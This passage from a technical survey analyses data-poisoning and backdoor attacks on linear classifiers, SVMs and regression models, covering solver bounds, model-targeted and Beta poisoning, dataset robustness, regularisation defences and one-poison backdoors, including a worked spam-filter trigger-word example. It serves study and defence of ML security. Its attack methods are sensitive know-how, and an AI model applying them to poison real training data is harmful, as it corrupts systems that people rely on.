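A global solver replaces each product of two variables with linear bounds that hold inside a box. If u and v both lie between 0 and 1, their product lies between max(0, u + v − 1) and min(u, v). At u = v = ½, these bounds allow anything from 0 to ½, although the true product is ¼. Splitting the box at u = ½ makes the bounds exact at that point. The solver keeps splitting boxes and solving the relaxed problems, which are convex. Because the bounds allow values that the true products can't take, the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on the damage of any real attack.

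The boxes must have finite sides. Regularisation ensures this by keeping the length of w below √((n + q) log 2/(2λ)), a limit that grows as regularisation weakens.

### Attacks in seconds, no proof in an hour

Moreira Costa and colleagues first measured how much damage an ordinary local solver could do. They trained on 30% of each of eight datasets, tested on the rest, set λ = 1 and repeated the experiment on five random splits. For each attack, they ran the solver from five random starting points and kept the best result. The poison percentages below are relative to the clean training set. The last column, which comes from one split, shows how far the best proven upper bound on the loss is above the loss from the best attack found.

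| Dataset | Task | Accuracy drop, 5% poison | Accuracy drop, 20% poison | Gap to upper bound, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | breast cancer diagnosis | 0.014 | 0.099 | 62.0% |
| Smarket | stock index direction | 0.012 | 0.003 | 4.2% |
| fgl | forensic glass type | 0.015 | 0.171 | 9.0% |
| College | type of university | 0.144 | 0.185 | 23.1% |
| OJ | orange juice brand | 0.035 | 0.093 | 19.9% |
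| Banknote | counterfeit detection | 0.132 | 0.287 | 18.4% |
| Ionosphere | radar signals | 0.027 | 0.099 | 18.3% |
| Spambase | spam filtering | 0.260 | 0.267 | 6.0% |

The small drops on Smarket mean little, since the clean model was right only 51% of the time. On every dataset but Spambase, an attack took less than a second on average, including all five starts. Attacks on Spambase took between 8 and 68 seconds, depending on the budget.

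To try to prove that an attack was the best possible, the team ran the global solver SCIP on both the direct formulation and the new one, each with two sets of limits on the variables. With eight datasets and four budgets, that made 128 runs of one hour each, and none certified an optimum.

On Biopsy at 5% poison, with 205 clean training points and 10 poisoned ones, the best attack found gave a clean loss of 45.55. The optimal loss must be at least this high, so 45.55 is the primal bound. The solver also proved that no attack could push the loss above 73.8, which is the dual bound. The optimum therefore lies between the two, and the gap is (73.8 − 45.55)/45.55, or 62%.

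A loss of 73.8 is about half of what a model would incur by giving every clean point a probability of 50%, so the bound rules out some very bad outcomes. But it only weakly limits the number of errors. Each misclassified point adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a total of 73.8 is compatible with up to 106 errors among the 205 points. On Spambase, the gap is small partly because the attack already raises the loss to 913, about 95% of what the 50% model would incur.

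The new formulation improved on a simple bound that needs no solver (149.0 for Biopsy) in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, while the direct one never did. With the tighter variable limits, it reduced the gap by a factor of up to 4.35, with a median of 1.6. But it was worse at finding attacks, and in some combinations it found none within the hour.

In the Biopsy case, three of the four versions reached the same loss, 45.55. This makes it plausible that the attack is close to the best possible and that the upper bound is loose, but it doesn't prove either. A defender who wants a guarantee has to use the upper bound.

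### Choosing the weights first

The products disappear if the attacker decides on the weights before choosing any points. This is a model-targeted attack, and Mei and Zhu's machine-teaching attack was an early version. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, gave a simple algorithm for reaching a target model w*:

1. Train on the clean data and the poison added so far.
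2. Find the labelled input on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set and repeat.

The target model fits each new point much better than the current model does, so retraining moves the current model towards the target. In the ten-point example, suppose inputs have length at most 1, labels are ±1 and the target slope is 0. The clean slope is 1, and the largest difference in loss occurs at (1, −1). Adding this point k times gives a slope of (10 − k)/(10 + k), which reaches the target at k = 10.

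Suya and colleagues measure the distance to the target by the largest loss difference found in step 2. With a convex loss of limited slope and a strongly convex penalty such as L2, they prove that within T steps the algorithm produces a model whose distance from the target is at most

(r(T) + A)/(γT).

A is how much higher the target model's training objective is on the clean data than the clean model's. The constant γ is positive and depends on the target and the regularisation. r(T) is the regret from online learning theory, which is the extra loss from choosing each model before seeing the next point, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. The regret grows no faster than log T, so the distance shrinks to zero as T grows. The target must be attainable, meaning that some training set would produce it.

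The proof treats the growing training set as a game over T rounds. The loss differences over all rounds add up to a limited total, so at least one of them must be small. A target that already fits the clean data fairly well has a small A and takes fewer poisoning points to reach.

The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned points. Take any rival model w that fits the clean data better than the target. Training will return the target only if the poison makes up for the rival's advantage, and one point can contribute no more than the largest loss difference between the two models. Without a penalty, the attacker therefore needs at least

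[L(w*) − L(w)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(w; x, y) − ℓ(w*; x, y)]

points, where L is the total loss on the clean data. A penalty adds a term to the top and another to the bottom. In the ten-point example with target 0, the bound works out to 10(2 − w)/(2 + w). The rival w = 1 shows only that the attacker needs four points, but w = 0.1 gives 9.05 and so requires ten. The algorithm used exactly ten, so in this case it is optimal.

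On real data, the number of points an attack uses matches the lower bound less closely. In one experiment, the attacker wanted an SVM that predicts income from census data, trained on 15,682 examples, to label one group of low-income people as high earners. The attack used 1,866 points and left the model with 0.5% accuracy on that group, while the lower bound for reaching the same model was 1,667. For an SVM that separates 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images and a target of roughly 5% error, the attack used 1,737 points and the bound was 874. In this second case, an attack with far fewer points might exist, or the bound might be loose.

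The method did much better against logistic regression than an earlier one by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The earlier method is designed to reproduce the target exactly using copies of only two distinct points. With 1,630 poisoning points each, the new attack cut the model's accuracy on another group in the income data to 0.5%, while the older one left it at 95.8%. In the digit experiments with SVMs, the two methods did about equally well.

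These guarantees apply to reaching a target model that the attacker has already chosen. They don't cover how to choose the target, which is now the hard part of the bilevel problem. Suya and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose it.

Many damaging models also cannot be produced with a small amount of poison. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared poisoning with overwriting a model's weights directly. For logistic regression on MNIST, directly changing the weight vector by half its length cut accuracy by about 23 percentage points. A poisoning attack that added poison equal to 3% of the clean data moved the weights nearly five times as far but cut accuracy by less than 3 points.

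They derived a threshold that explains part of the difference. Training produces the target weights w* only if the poison's total gradient there cancels the clean data's. In logistic regression, a poisoned point with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m) along the direction of w*, which is never below about −0.28, however large the input. If g is the average clean gradient at w*, the poison must amount to at least (w*·g)/0.28 times the clean data. When w*·g is negative, the threshold is zero. Squared loss has no such limit, so any target can be reached, however small the share of poison, if inputs and labels are unbounded.

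This is consistent with the earlier finding that one distant point can reverse logistic regression in the ten-point example, because the reversed slope can be tiny. With one poisoned point, the threshold allows slopes down to about −0.054, which is enough to misclassify all ten clean points. A slope of −0.5 would take at least 12 poisoned points and do no further harm to accuracy. A high threshold for one bad model therefore doesn't protect the learner from other bad models.

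### Placing poison in the densest region

Another shortcut ignores the trained model altogether. In 2021, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, in *The Hammer and the Nut*, proposed Beta poisoning, which places a wrongly labelled point where examples of the other class are most concentrated. If the victim class has N validation examples xᵢ, the attack maximises the estimated density

(1/N) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h),

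where h is the average distance between pairs of those examples. The model's weights don't appear, so the attacker never retrains the classifier and doesn't need the real training set.

The attack also builds each point as a weighted combination of a few randomly chosen examples from the victim class. Gradient ascent then adjusts only the weights, which are the β coefficients that give the method its name. Fifteen coefficients were enough for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and 30 were enough for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each.

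Beta poisoning was much faster than gradient attacks on the bilevel problem. It made 100 poisoned digits in about 11 seconds, while the gradient attacks took 123 to 168 seconds against SVMs and 261 to 460 seconds against logistic regression. Against a logistic regression that tells frogs from ships, with the stronger of two regularisation settings, it made 75 poisoned images in 9 seconds instead of 16,851 (nearly five hours). In both experiments the poison made up 20% of the final training set.

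Cinà and colleagues report that Beta poisoning did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. They describe the slower gradient attacks as solving the bilevel problem exactly, but a gradient search can stop at a local optimum. The comparison therefore shows that Beta poisoning can compete with a gradient search, but not how close either comes to the best attack. In a two-dimensional illustration from the same paper, the most damaging position is far from the dense region that Beta poisoning chooses.

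How much the shortcut weakens the attack probably depends on the limits on feature values. In the ten-point example, the method would add (1, −1), because the positive class is densest at x = 1. That is the best choice when inputs can't be longer than 1, but a poor one without that limit. Pixel values have fixed limits, which may help explain why the shortcut did well on images. The chosen points also sit among examples with the opposite label, so a defender could look for them by comparing the labels of neighbouring points.

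### Two regression problems

In regression, the difficulty of finding the best attack depends heavily on details such as the type of data. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) studies data that mix numbers with categories, such as a house's size and its neighbourhood. Each category is encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the attacker has to make yes-or-no choices as well as continuous ones. The optimality conditions then contain products of three unknowns, two from the poisoned features and one from the model's weights. The commercial solver Gurobi found the proven optimum only for toy problems with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type.

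For larger problems, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues alternate between two steps. First, a local solver adjusts the numerical features in batches while holding the other poisoned points fixed. Then, for each poisoned point, the attack tries the categories with the largest weights and those with the smallest, and keeps whichever choice pushes the prediction further from its target. Better handling of the numerical features alone raised the model's squared error by 0.01% to 7.79% compared with an earlier local method, so the earlier attacks were not optimal.

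The second problem comes from databases. A learned index uses a model to predict where a key sits in a sorted list, then searches near the predicted position. Many of these indexes contain simple linear regressions from key to position. An attacker who inserts one key also shifts the position of every later key by one. The attacker wants to make the fitted line as inaccurate as possible, which slows down the search.

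Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) proved in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* that the best attack is easy to find when the attacker adds a single poisoned key. As the new key moves through the gap between two existing keys, the error only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises, so the best position is always next to an existing key. The attacker can check all those positions in time proportional to the number of keys. This problem isn't convex either, so non-convexity alone doesn't make an attack hard to compute.

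When an attacker adds several poisoned keys, choosing the best one at each step can miss the best combination. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, this greedy method inserts 12 and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38. Still, the greedy attack usually comes close to the optimum. On sets of 50 keys with up to five poisoned ones, where researchers could compute the optimum, it always reached at least 93% of the maximum error.

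Sato and colleagues also found an upper bound on the error an attack can cause that is quick to compute for larger problems. In their main comparison, the bound was at most 1.25 times the error from the greedy attack, and 1.03 times on average. When poisoning reached 20% of the original keys, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long.

This bound is much tighter than most of those for logistic regression. Two features of the problem help. First, the attacker maximises the same error that the learner minimises, on the same poisoned data. Letting the learner choose the slope first and the attacker respond can only raise the final error, so solving this easier problem gives an upper bound. In the logistic regression attack, the learner fits the poisoned data while the attacker cares only about the clean points, so the order of moves can't be swapped in the same way. Second, the keys lie on a line,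 so there are few positions to check, whereas a poisoned email or image can vary in hundreds of directions at once.

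## Why do some datasets resist poisoning while others do not?

The same attack with the same budget can do much more damage on one dataset than on another. For instance, the attacks that Moreira Costa and colleagues computed reduced accuracy far more on Spambase than on Biopsy. A small drop could mean that the data are hard to poison, or that the attack missed the most harmful points. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for properties of the data that would explain such differences.

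One study tested four attacks, including a gradient attack and the model-targeted attack, against linear SVMs and logistic regression on seven datasets. The poison equalled 3% of the clean data, and the learner used no defence. The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the strongest attack added between 2.4 and 33.1 percentage points to the SVM's error, depending on the dataset.

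A classifier's error on clean data doesn't predict how much damage poisoning will do. An SVM that predicts income from census data (the Adult dataset) was wrong 21.5% of the time on clean data, and poisoning added only 3.2 percentage points. Suya and colleagues removed from the Enron spam dataset the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. The SVM's clean error was then 0.2%, and poisoning added 33.1 points.

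### Separation, spread and room for poison

Let w be the weights of the classifier trained on clean data. Three quantities describe the task along the direction of w:

- **Sep** is the distance between the average values of w·x in the two classes.
- **SD** is the spread of w·x within the classes: the square root of the two class variances, averaged in proportion to class size.
- **Size** is the largest value of w·x minus the smallest, over all the inputs the attacker may supply.

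Doubling w doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. They expect datasets with high values of both to be more resistant to poisoning. In the ten-point example, Sep/Size is 1 when inputs can have length at most 1. Raising that limit to 11 lowers the ratio to about 0.09 and lets one poisoned point reverse the classifier.

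### An exact answer in one dimension

Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for one simple kind of data. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with means γ₁ ≤ γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The attacker adds poisoned points equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data, with inputs between −u and u and either label. Training minimizes the hinge loss without a penalty, choosing an offset b and a weight of +1 or −1, which sets the classifier's direction. The midpoint between the class means must lie at least 1 from either end of the attacker's range.

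The best attack then needs only two distinct points, x = −u with label +1 and x = u with label −1, in some proportion. If this poison can reverse the direction, the error becomes

Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This equals 1 minus the clean error. If it can't, the poison only shifts the boundary by some distance s, and the error is

½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/2σ).

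The distance s is limited because changing b by 1 changes the hinge loss on a poisoned point by at most 1. The boundary stops moving where the slope of the clean loss reaches ε.

When the class means are −2 and 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.03, the clean error is 2.28%. The average hinge loss on the clean data is 0.08 if the classifier points in the correct direction and 3.00 if it is reversed. A poisoned point has an average loss of 1 + u in the correct direction and zero in the reversed one. Training therefore reverses the classifier once 0.08 + 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 3.00, which happens when u is about 96. For any smaller u, the boundary moves by about 0.12 and the error rises only to 2.36%.

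Fixing the size of the weight makes distant poison look less dangerous than it is. If the size is also learned in training, the reversal occurs at a u of about 67, by the condition from the ten-point example (a negative Σyᵢxᵢ). Distant poison can also do harm at smaller values of u by shrinking the weight. The boundary lies at −b/w, so when w is small, a small change in b moves the boundary a long way. In simulations with a free weight, Suya and colleagues found that once u was large enough, the error rose gradually with u, and it rose more when the classes overlapped more.

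### A bound for any linear classifier

For data of any shape, Suya and colleagues prove an upper bound. Leaving the penalty aside, for an SVM it is

error after poisoning ≤ L + ε(1 + Size),

where L is the clean model's average hinge loss on clean data. The proof compares the poisoned model with the clean one. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error is no larger than its loss on the clean data. Adding its loss on the poison can only increase the total. Because training minimises this total, the clean model's total must be at least as large. The clean model's loss on a poisoned point is at most 1 + Size, provided its boundary passes through the range of inputs the attacker may use.

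L is small when the classes are far apart and tightly grouped, and Size is small when the poison is tightly limited. Both lower the bound on error. A low bound guarantees resistance, but a dataset with a high bound may still be resistant. When the clean model in the comparison is replaced with a better choice, the approximate upper limits on error at 3% poison are 20.1% for telling 1s from 7s and 34.9% for telling dogs from fish. The best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. There is no proof that a better attack would fail, even on the digit task, which resisted every attack tried.

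### How well the ratios predict damage

These are the results for linear SVMs, with both ratios computed on the test points that the clean model classifies correctly:

| Dataset | Clean error | Error added by poison | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
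| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

By both ratios, the two spam datasets are the most vulnerable. A likely reason is that an ordinary email uses few of the words in a large vocabulary, while a poisoned one can use many. This may also explain why accuracy fell so much on Spambase.

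Adult's high Sep/SD depends on leaving out the points the clean model already gets wrong. When every test point is included, it drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although poisoning did ten times as much damage on Enron. Suya and colleagues leave these points out because poisoning can't add an error where there already is one. Sep/Size doesn't need this adjustment. Computed on all test points, it ranks the seven datasets in order of damage, apart from ties.

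Seven datasets are limited evidence for a general rule, especially since three are digit pairs and two are versions of the same emails. Suya and colleagues therefore also altered the task of telling 1s from 7s. First they let poisoned pixels exceed their normal maximum of 1, which leaves the clean data and Sep/SD unchanged. With a maximum of 2, Sep/Size fell to 0.12 and the damage rose from 2.4 to 3.6 points. With a maximum of 10, Sep/Size fell to 0.02 and the damage reached 15.6 points.

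In another test, they kept the normal pixel limits but replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. Replacing 30% of the correctly classified images lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and Sep/Size to 0.12, and raised the damage to 8.1 points. The larger pixel range produced the same Sep/Size but only 3.6 points of damage, so crowding near the boundary seems to matter independently of Sep/Size. A small shift in the boundary misclassifies more points when many lie close to it.

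The ratios rank datasets but don't predict how many errors poisoning will cause. They were also less reliable when Suya and colleagues compared different neural networks. A large network trained on CIFAR-10 had higher values of both ratios than a small one trained on MNIST, yet poisoning increased the large network's error more (13.7 points against 9.6).

Whether a dataset counts as resistant also depends on the measure. The SVM for 6s and 9s is in the resistant group, but its error rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.0%. For targeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues measure the smallest number of training labels that must change before some linear classifier can fit all the labels and also misclassify a chosen test input. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among thousands was enough for such a classifier to label it a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average share of labels that had to change was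 as low as 3%. A dataset can therefore resist poisoning on average even though some individual predictions are easy to change.

### Changing the features

When a linear classifier uses features from a frozen neural network, the network determines how far apart the classes are. Suya and colleagues trained classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10. They used features from LeNet, a small early network, and from ResNet-18, a deeper one, at several stages of its training. They limited each feature of a poisoned point to the range seen in clean data.

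Deeper and longer-trained networks gave higher values of both ratios, and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the damage was −0.98. The training data for these networks included trucks and ships, which might not be true of a borrowed network. Removing both classes from that data weakened the correlation to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size, but better networks still gave more resistant classifiers. All these correlations come from a small number of networks.

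The learner can therefore make poisoning harder without identifying any poisoned points, provided the borrowed network is clean. But good features are not enough if the attacker can place poisoned points over a wide range. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than the 4-versus-9 digit task, but its Sep/Size is only about a third as large, and poisoning did more damage to it.

### What regularisation contributes

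Regularisation affects the bound through the size of the weights. Halving the weights halves Size, but it usually raises the clean loss L because correctly classified points have smaller margins. A larger λ also directly limits how much each training point can add to the weights. With the hinge or logistic loss, a point's dual weight is at most 1/(nλ), so doubling λ halves the maximum contribution of a point of a given length.

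This protection does not prevent the reversal in the ten-point example at any value of λ. Small weights can even help the attacker if the offset b is not penalized, because the same change in b moves the boundary further when the weights are small.

Robust statistics formalizes the idea that no single point should matter too much. A method has a bounded influence function if a tiny amount of contamination, wherever it lies, has a limited effect per unit of weight. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions under which a kernel classifier's influence function exists and is bounded. The special cases it covers include kernel logistic regression, SVMs, least squares and the loss used in AdaBoost.

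For regression, Christmann and Van Messem proved in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* that many SVMs have bounded influence if the kernel and the slope of the loss are both bounded. The RBF kernel is bounded, while the linear kernel is bounded only if the length of the inputs is limited. In classification, even the squared loss can give bounded influence when the kernel is bounded, because the labels are only ±1 and regularisation limits the scores, which together keep the slope of the loss bounded.

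Bounded influence limits only how quickly the effect of poisoning grows when the poisoning fraction is zero, so an attacker with many points can still do great damage. In the ten-point example with inputs of length at most 1, one flipped point changes no predictions, but eleven reverse them all. In the label-flipping experiments, the RBF classifiers were easier to damage than the linear ones, even though the RBF kernel is bounded.

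Strong enough regularisation can also limit the effect of many points. Suppose an attacker replaces a share ε of the data used to train an RBF classifier without an offset, using the hinge or logistic loss. Each point contributes a gradient of length at most 1, so this changes the average gradient by at most 2ε. The penalty gives the training objective a curvature of at least λ, so the weights move by at most 2ε/λ. Because the RBF kernel gives every transformed input a length of 1, each score also changes by at most 2ε/λ.

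For an SVM with 100 training points and C = 1, λ is 0.01. Under this limit, replacing 3% of the data could change a score by up to 6. The hinge loss stops penalising a point once its score reaches 1 on the correct side, so a limit of 6 rules out very little. Raising λ to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.6, which would protect predictions whose scores are more than 0.6 from zero, but regularisation this strong may reduce accuracy on clean data.

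### When the learner tunes λ again

Most of the attacks described so far assume that λ stays the same however much poison the attacker adds. In practice, a learner may choose it by trying different values and measuring the error on held-out data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, included this choice in the attack:

minimise over λ, maximise over P in Δ: loss on V of θ*(P, λ),
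where θ*(P, λ) minimises the training objective with penalty λ.

V is a small set of trusted data that the attacker knows but can't change. The search alternates between training the model and taking a gradient step, which changes the poison to raise the loss on V and changes λ to lower that loss.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained logistic regression on a two-feature dataset with 16 points per class, then added one poisoned point. That point could tilt the decision boundary a long way without regularisation, but barely moved it when regularisation was strong. The regularisation strength λ that worked best on the trusted data was much larger when the poisoned point lay where it could do the most harm.

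They then attacked logistic regression on three image tasks, such as telling 0s from 8s, with 5,000 training images each and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training images. The test error rose steeply with no regularisation, or with a regularisation strength λ chosen on clean data and then fixed. A very large fixed λ kept the rise moderate but gave a higher error without an attack. Tuning λ on the trusted data avoided most of this trade-off. The error was about as low as with no regularisation when there was no attack, and close to that of the very large λ under heavy poisoning.

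The tuned λ rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off. An L1 penalty protected about as well as an L2 penalty. Feature rankings were more stable with the tuned λ than with no regularisation, but less stable than with a very large λ.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the feature-selection attacks of Xiao and colleagues gave too pessimistic a picture because they kept λ fixed. That is fair for a learner who can tune λ on trusted data. Moreira Costa and colleagues also fixed λ, at 1 for every budget, so their figures may overstate the damage to such a learner too. But a learner who tunes λ by cross-validation on the poisoned training set can't count on the same protection, because they have no clean data on which to detect the harm. The gradient search may also have missed stronger attacks on the tuned model.

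More trusted data did not always help, because the attacker could use it too. Under attack, the tuned model had a lower test error with a smaller trusted set on the digits and a clothing task, but with a larger set when telling aeroplanes from frogs.

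## How is a backdoor planted in a linear classifier, and how few examples does it take?

A linear classifier has a weight for every feature, including features that no clean example uses. One poisoned example can be enough to set such a weight, which the attacker can exploit later.

For example, a spam filter might classify emails by their word counts, with label +1 for legitimate mail and −1 for spam. The attacker makes up a word that no training email contains and sends one message containing only that word, written twice. The message enters the training set with the label +1. If u is the unit vector for the new word's count, the poisoned point is 2u. The learner trains an SVM without an offset, minimising ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, with C = 1.

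Let a be the weight of the new word. The clean emails don't contain the word, so a appears in only two terms of the training objective:

½a² + max(0, 1 − 2a).

The slope is negative (a − 2) below a = 0.5 and positive (a) above it, so the minimum is at a = 0.5. Later, the attacker adds the word eight times, which amounts to four times the poison, to a spam message with a score of −3. The score rises by 8 × 0.5 = 4, to +1, and the filter lets the message through. Emails without the word get the same scores as they would have without the attack.

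### Why the clean predictions don't change

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that this works for any direction in which the clean data have no component. The weight vector is the sum of a part along the poison and a remainder at right angles to it. Only the remainder affects the scores of clean points, and only the part along the poison affects the poison's score. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to ‖w‖². Training therefore splits into two separate problems, and the one with the clean data is the same as it would be without the poison.

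To check this, they added a feature that was zero in every clean example and put the poison in that feature. On 100 test inputs, the outputs of the clean and poisoned models matched to two decimal places.

Their proofs cover the hinge and squared losses, but the splitting argument works for any loss. In the spam example with C = 1, logistic regression gives the new word a weight of about 0.52 and a ridge classifier gives it about 0.44. The same eight words get the spam message past both classifiers.

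The argument requires a model without an offset. If the learner also fits an offset b, the poison affects b too, and clean scores can shift slightly. The strength of this effect is the poison's dual weight, which is 0.25 in the SVM example when b is near zero. The effect is mild because no single email can have a dual weight above C = 1. A poison of length r has a dual weight of about 1/r², so a longer poison affects the offset even less.

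### Length and number

When a single poison of length r lies in an unused direction, the SVM gives that direction a weight of Cr or 1/r, whichever is smaller. The weight peaks at r = 1/√C, where the SVM first fits the poison fully, with a score of 1, and falls as r increases further. With C = 1, a poison of length 1 produces a weight of 1, but a poison of length 100 produces a weight of only 0.01, so the attacker needs a trigger 100 times longer for the same effect.

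Several short poisons can replace a long one. With m copies, the SVM fits them fully once

m ≥ 1/(Cr²) = nλ/r².

For 1,000 training points and λ = 0.01, the attacker needs either one poisoned example of length about 3.2 or ten of length 1. If the learner keeps λ fixed as the training set size n grows, the number of poisoned examples of a given length must grow in proportion to n, so a single example is enough only if the attacker can make it longer. The attack can still work below this threshold, because a shorter poisoned example still adds some weight to the classifier and a longer trigger can make up the difference.

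An attacker may find an unused direction without seeing any training data. For example, they could use a made-up word, or the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in the training images. An unused direction gives a model a simple form of memorisation capacity, the ability to fit extra examples while still fitting those it already fits. But many datasets have no entirely unused direction, or none that an outsider could identify.

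### A random direction

For such datasets, the 2026 revision of the paper has the attacker pick a direction at random. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector. With 784 features, as in MNIST, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√784, or 0.04. The attacker needs a larger bound, τ, on this cosine so that it holds for all n training points at once. For 1,000 points and a 99% chance of success, the paper's formula gives a τ of about 0.16 with 784 features. Reducing τ to 0.1 takes roughly 2,000 features.

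The attacker can plant the backdoor knowing only the training set's size n, the regularisation constant C, the largest length R of a clean input, and a number B such that the model's scores stay between −B and B, without knowing any individual training point. According to Peinemann and colleagues, earlier guarantees for attackers with limited knowledge required poisoning either a fixed share of the training set or a large constant number of examples.

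The proof assumes that the attack has failed and derives a contradiction. Let the poison xₚ have length r and label +1.

1. Suppose the trained SVM gives the poison a score below 1. The hinge loss still penalises it, so it pulls the weights towards itself with full strength C.
2. Consider how the training objective changes as the weights move in the direction of xₚ. The penalty contributes a slope of w·xₚ, which is less than 1 by assumption. The clean points contribute at most CnτRr, because each dot product xᵢ·xₚ is at most τRr in size. The poison contributes −Cr².
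3. The total slope is therefore less than 1 + CnτRr − Cr². If r is large enough, this is negative, so moving the weights towards xₚ would lower the objective. But then the SVM was not at its minimum, which contradicts the assumption that training had finished.

The trained SVM must therefore give the poison a score of at least 1 whenever

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

If the direction is unused, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, as before.

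The trigger is B times the poison. Since the poison scores at least 1, adding the trigger raises any input's score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so every triggered input scores at least zero and is assigned to the attacker's class. Because the training objective is convex, training can't converge to a solution without the backdoor.

### How long is the poison?

The required length can be very large. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the formula gives r just above 100, so the poison is about 100 times as long as the longest clean point. If clean scores go down to −3, the trigger is about 300 times as long as the longest clean point. Neither can fit in an image with limited pixel values, and a filter that discards unusually long training points would remove the poison. Peinemann and colleagues state that they do not study detection.

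More features make the attack easier, because τ shrinks roughly as 1/√d for d features. If C stays fixed, the guaranteed length grows almost in proportion to n, the number of training examples.

The guarantee is also very pessimistic. It covers the worst case, in which every clean point violates the margin and pushes against the poison as hard as the bound permits. In practice, many points have a dual weight of zero and don't push at all, and the others partly cancel because some push in the opposite direction. A much shorter poison may therefore work, but the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

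When the clean data do use the chosen direction, the guarantee about clean data is also weaker, because the poisoned model can differ from the clean one. The paper shows that the poisoned model's risk on clean data is at most its risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, divided by 1 − 1/n. For 1,000 points, dividing by this factor raises the bound by only about 0.1%. But the bound is useful only if the trained model has low risk on the mixture.

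In the ten-point example from the earlier sections, one distant point reverses the classifier, which then gets ten of the eleven training points wrong. The bound on its clean error is 10/11 divided by 1 − 1/11, which equals 1, so the bound doesn't rule out errors on all the clean data, and the classifier does get all ten clean points wrong. Whether a real attack preserves clean accuracy therefore has to be measured.

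### Results on four datasets

The first version of the paper tested the attack on two classification and two regression datasets. The team used half of each dataset for training, set C = 1 and averaged over five random splits. They chose the direction in which the data vary least instead of a random one. An attacker can find this direction only with access to the data or to a similar sample. Both classification attacks used a single poison of length 10.

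| Dataset | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with poison | Attack success without poison | Attack success with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 82.89% | 81.81% | 18.33% | 100% |
| Phishing (websites) | 92.47% | 92.37% | 0.02% | 100% |

On Phishing, the poison did almost no harm to ordinary predictions. On Spambase, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, or about 25 extra errors among the roughly 2,300 test emails. This is a small drawback for the attacker, but a noticeable effect for one training example.

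The Spambase figure of 18.33% is an average with a standard deviation of 36.65 points. Four splits at zero and one at about 92% would give these numbers. If that is what happened, the trigger alone fooled the unpoisoned classifier in one split, because the classifier already had enough weight in the chosen direction. A long trigger can change predictions without any backdoor, so an attack success rate means little unless one also tests the trigger on a clean model.

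In the regression experiments, the poison had length 1. On the Parkinson's data, which link voice measurements to motor impairment, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs rose only from 0.165 to 0.166. On triggered inputs, the mean squared distance from the attacker's chosen value fell from 3.852 to zero. The attack also succeeded on every triggered input in the other dataset, where the task is to predict the age of abalone from physical measurements. Hitting an exact value is harder than changing a class. In the regression theorem, the attacker queries the poisoned model to work out how large a trigger each input needs.

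A poison of length 10 was enough on Spambase, although a worst-case guarantee would require a much longer one. The data's variance in the chosen direction was 0.0004, so the standard deviation was 0.02. If the values centre on zero, about 2,300 training emails could counteract the poison with a combined strength of at most 46, so the slope argument would require a poison about 46 long.

The revised paper also includes tests on neural networks, using Covertype, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reports complete success with poisons far shorter than the theoretical lengths. On CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than an ordinary input can be. We can't infer from these tests how short a poison can be when the target is a linear classifier.

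### One point with full knowledge

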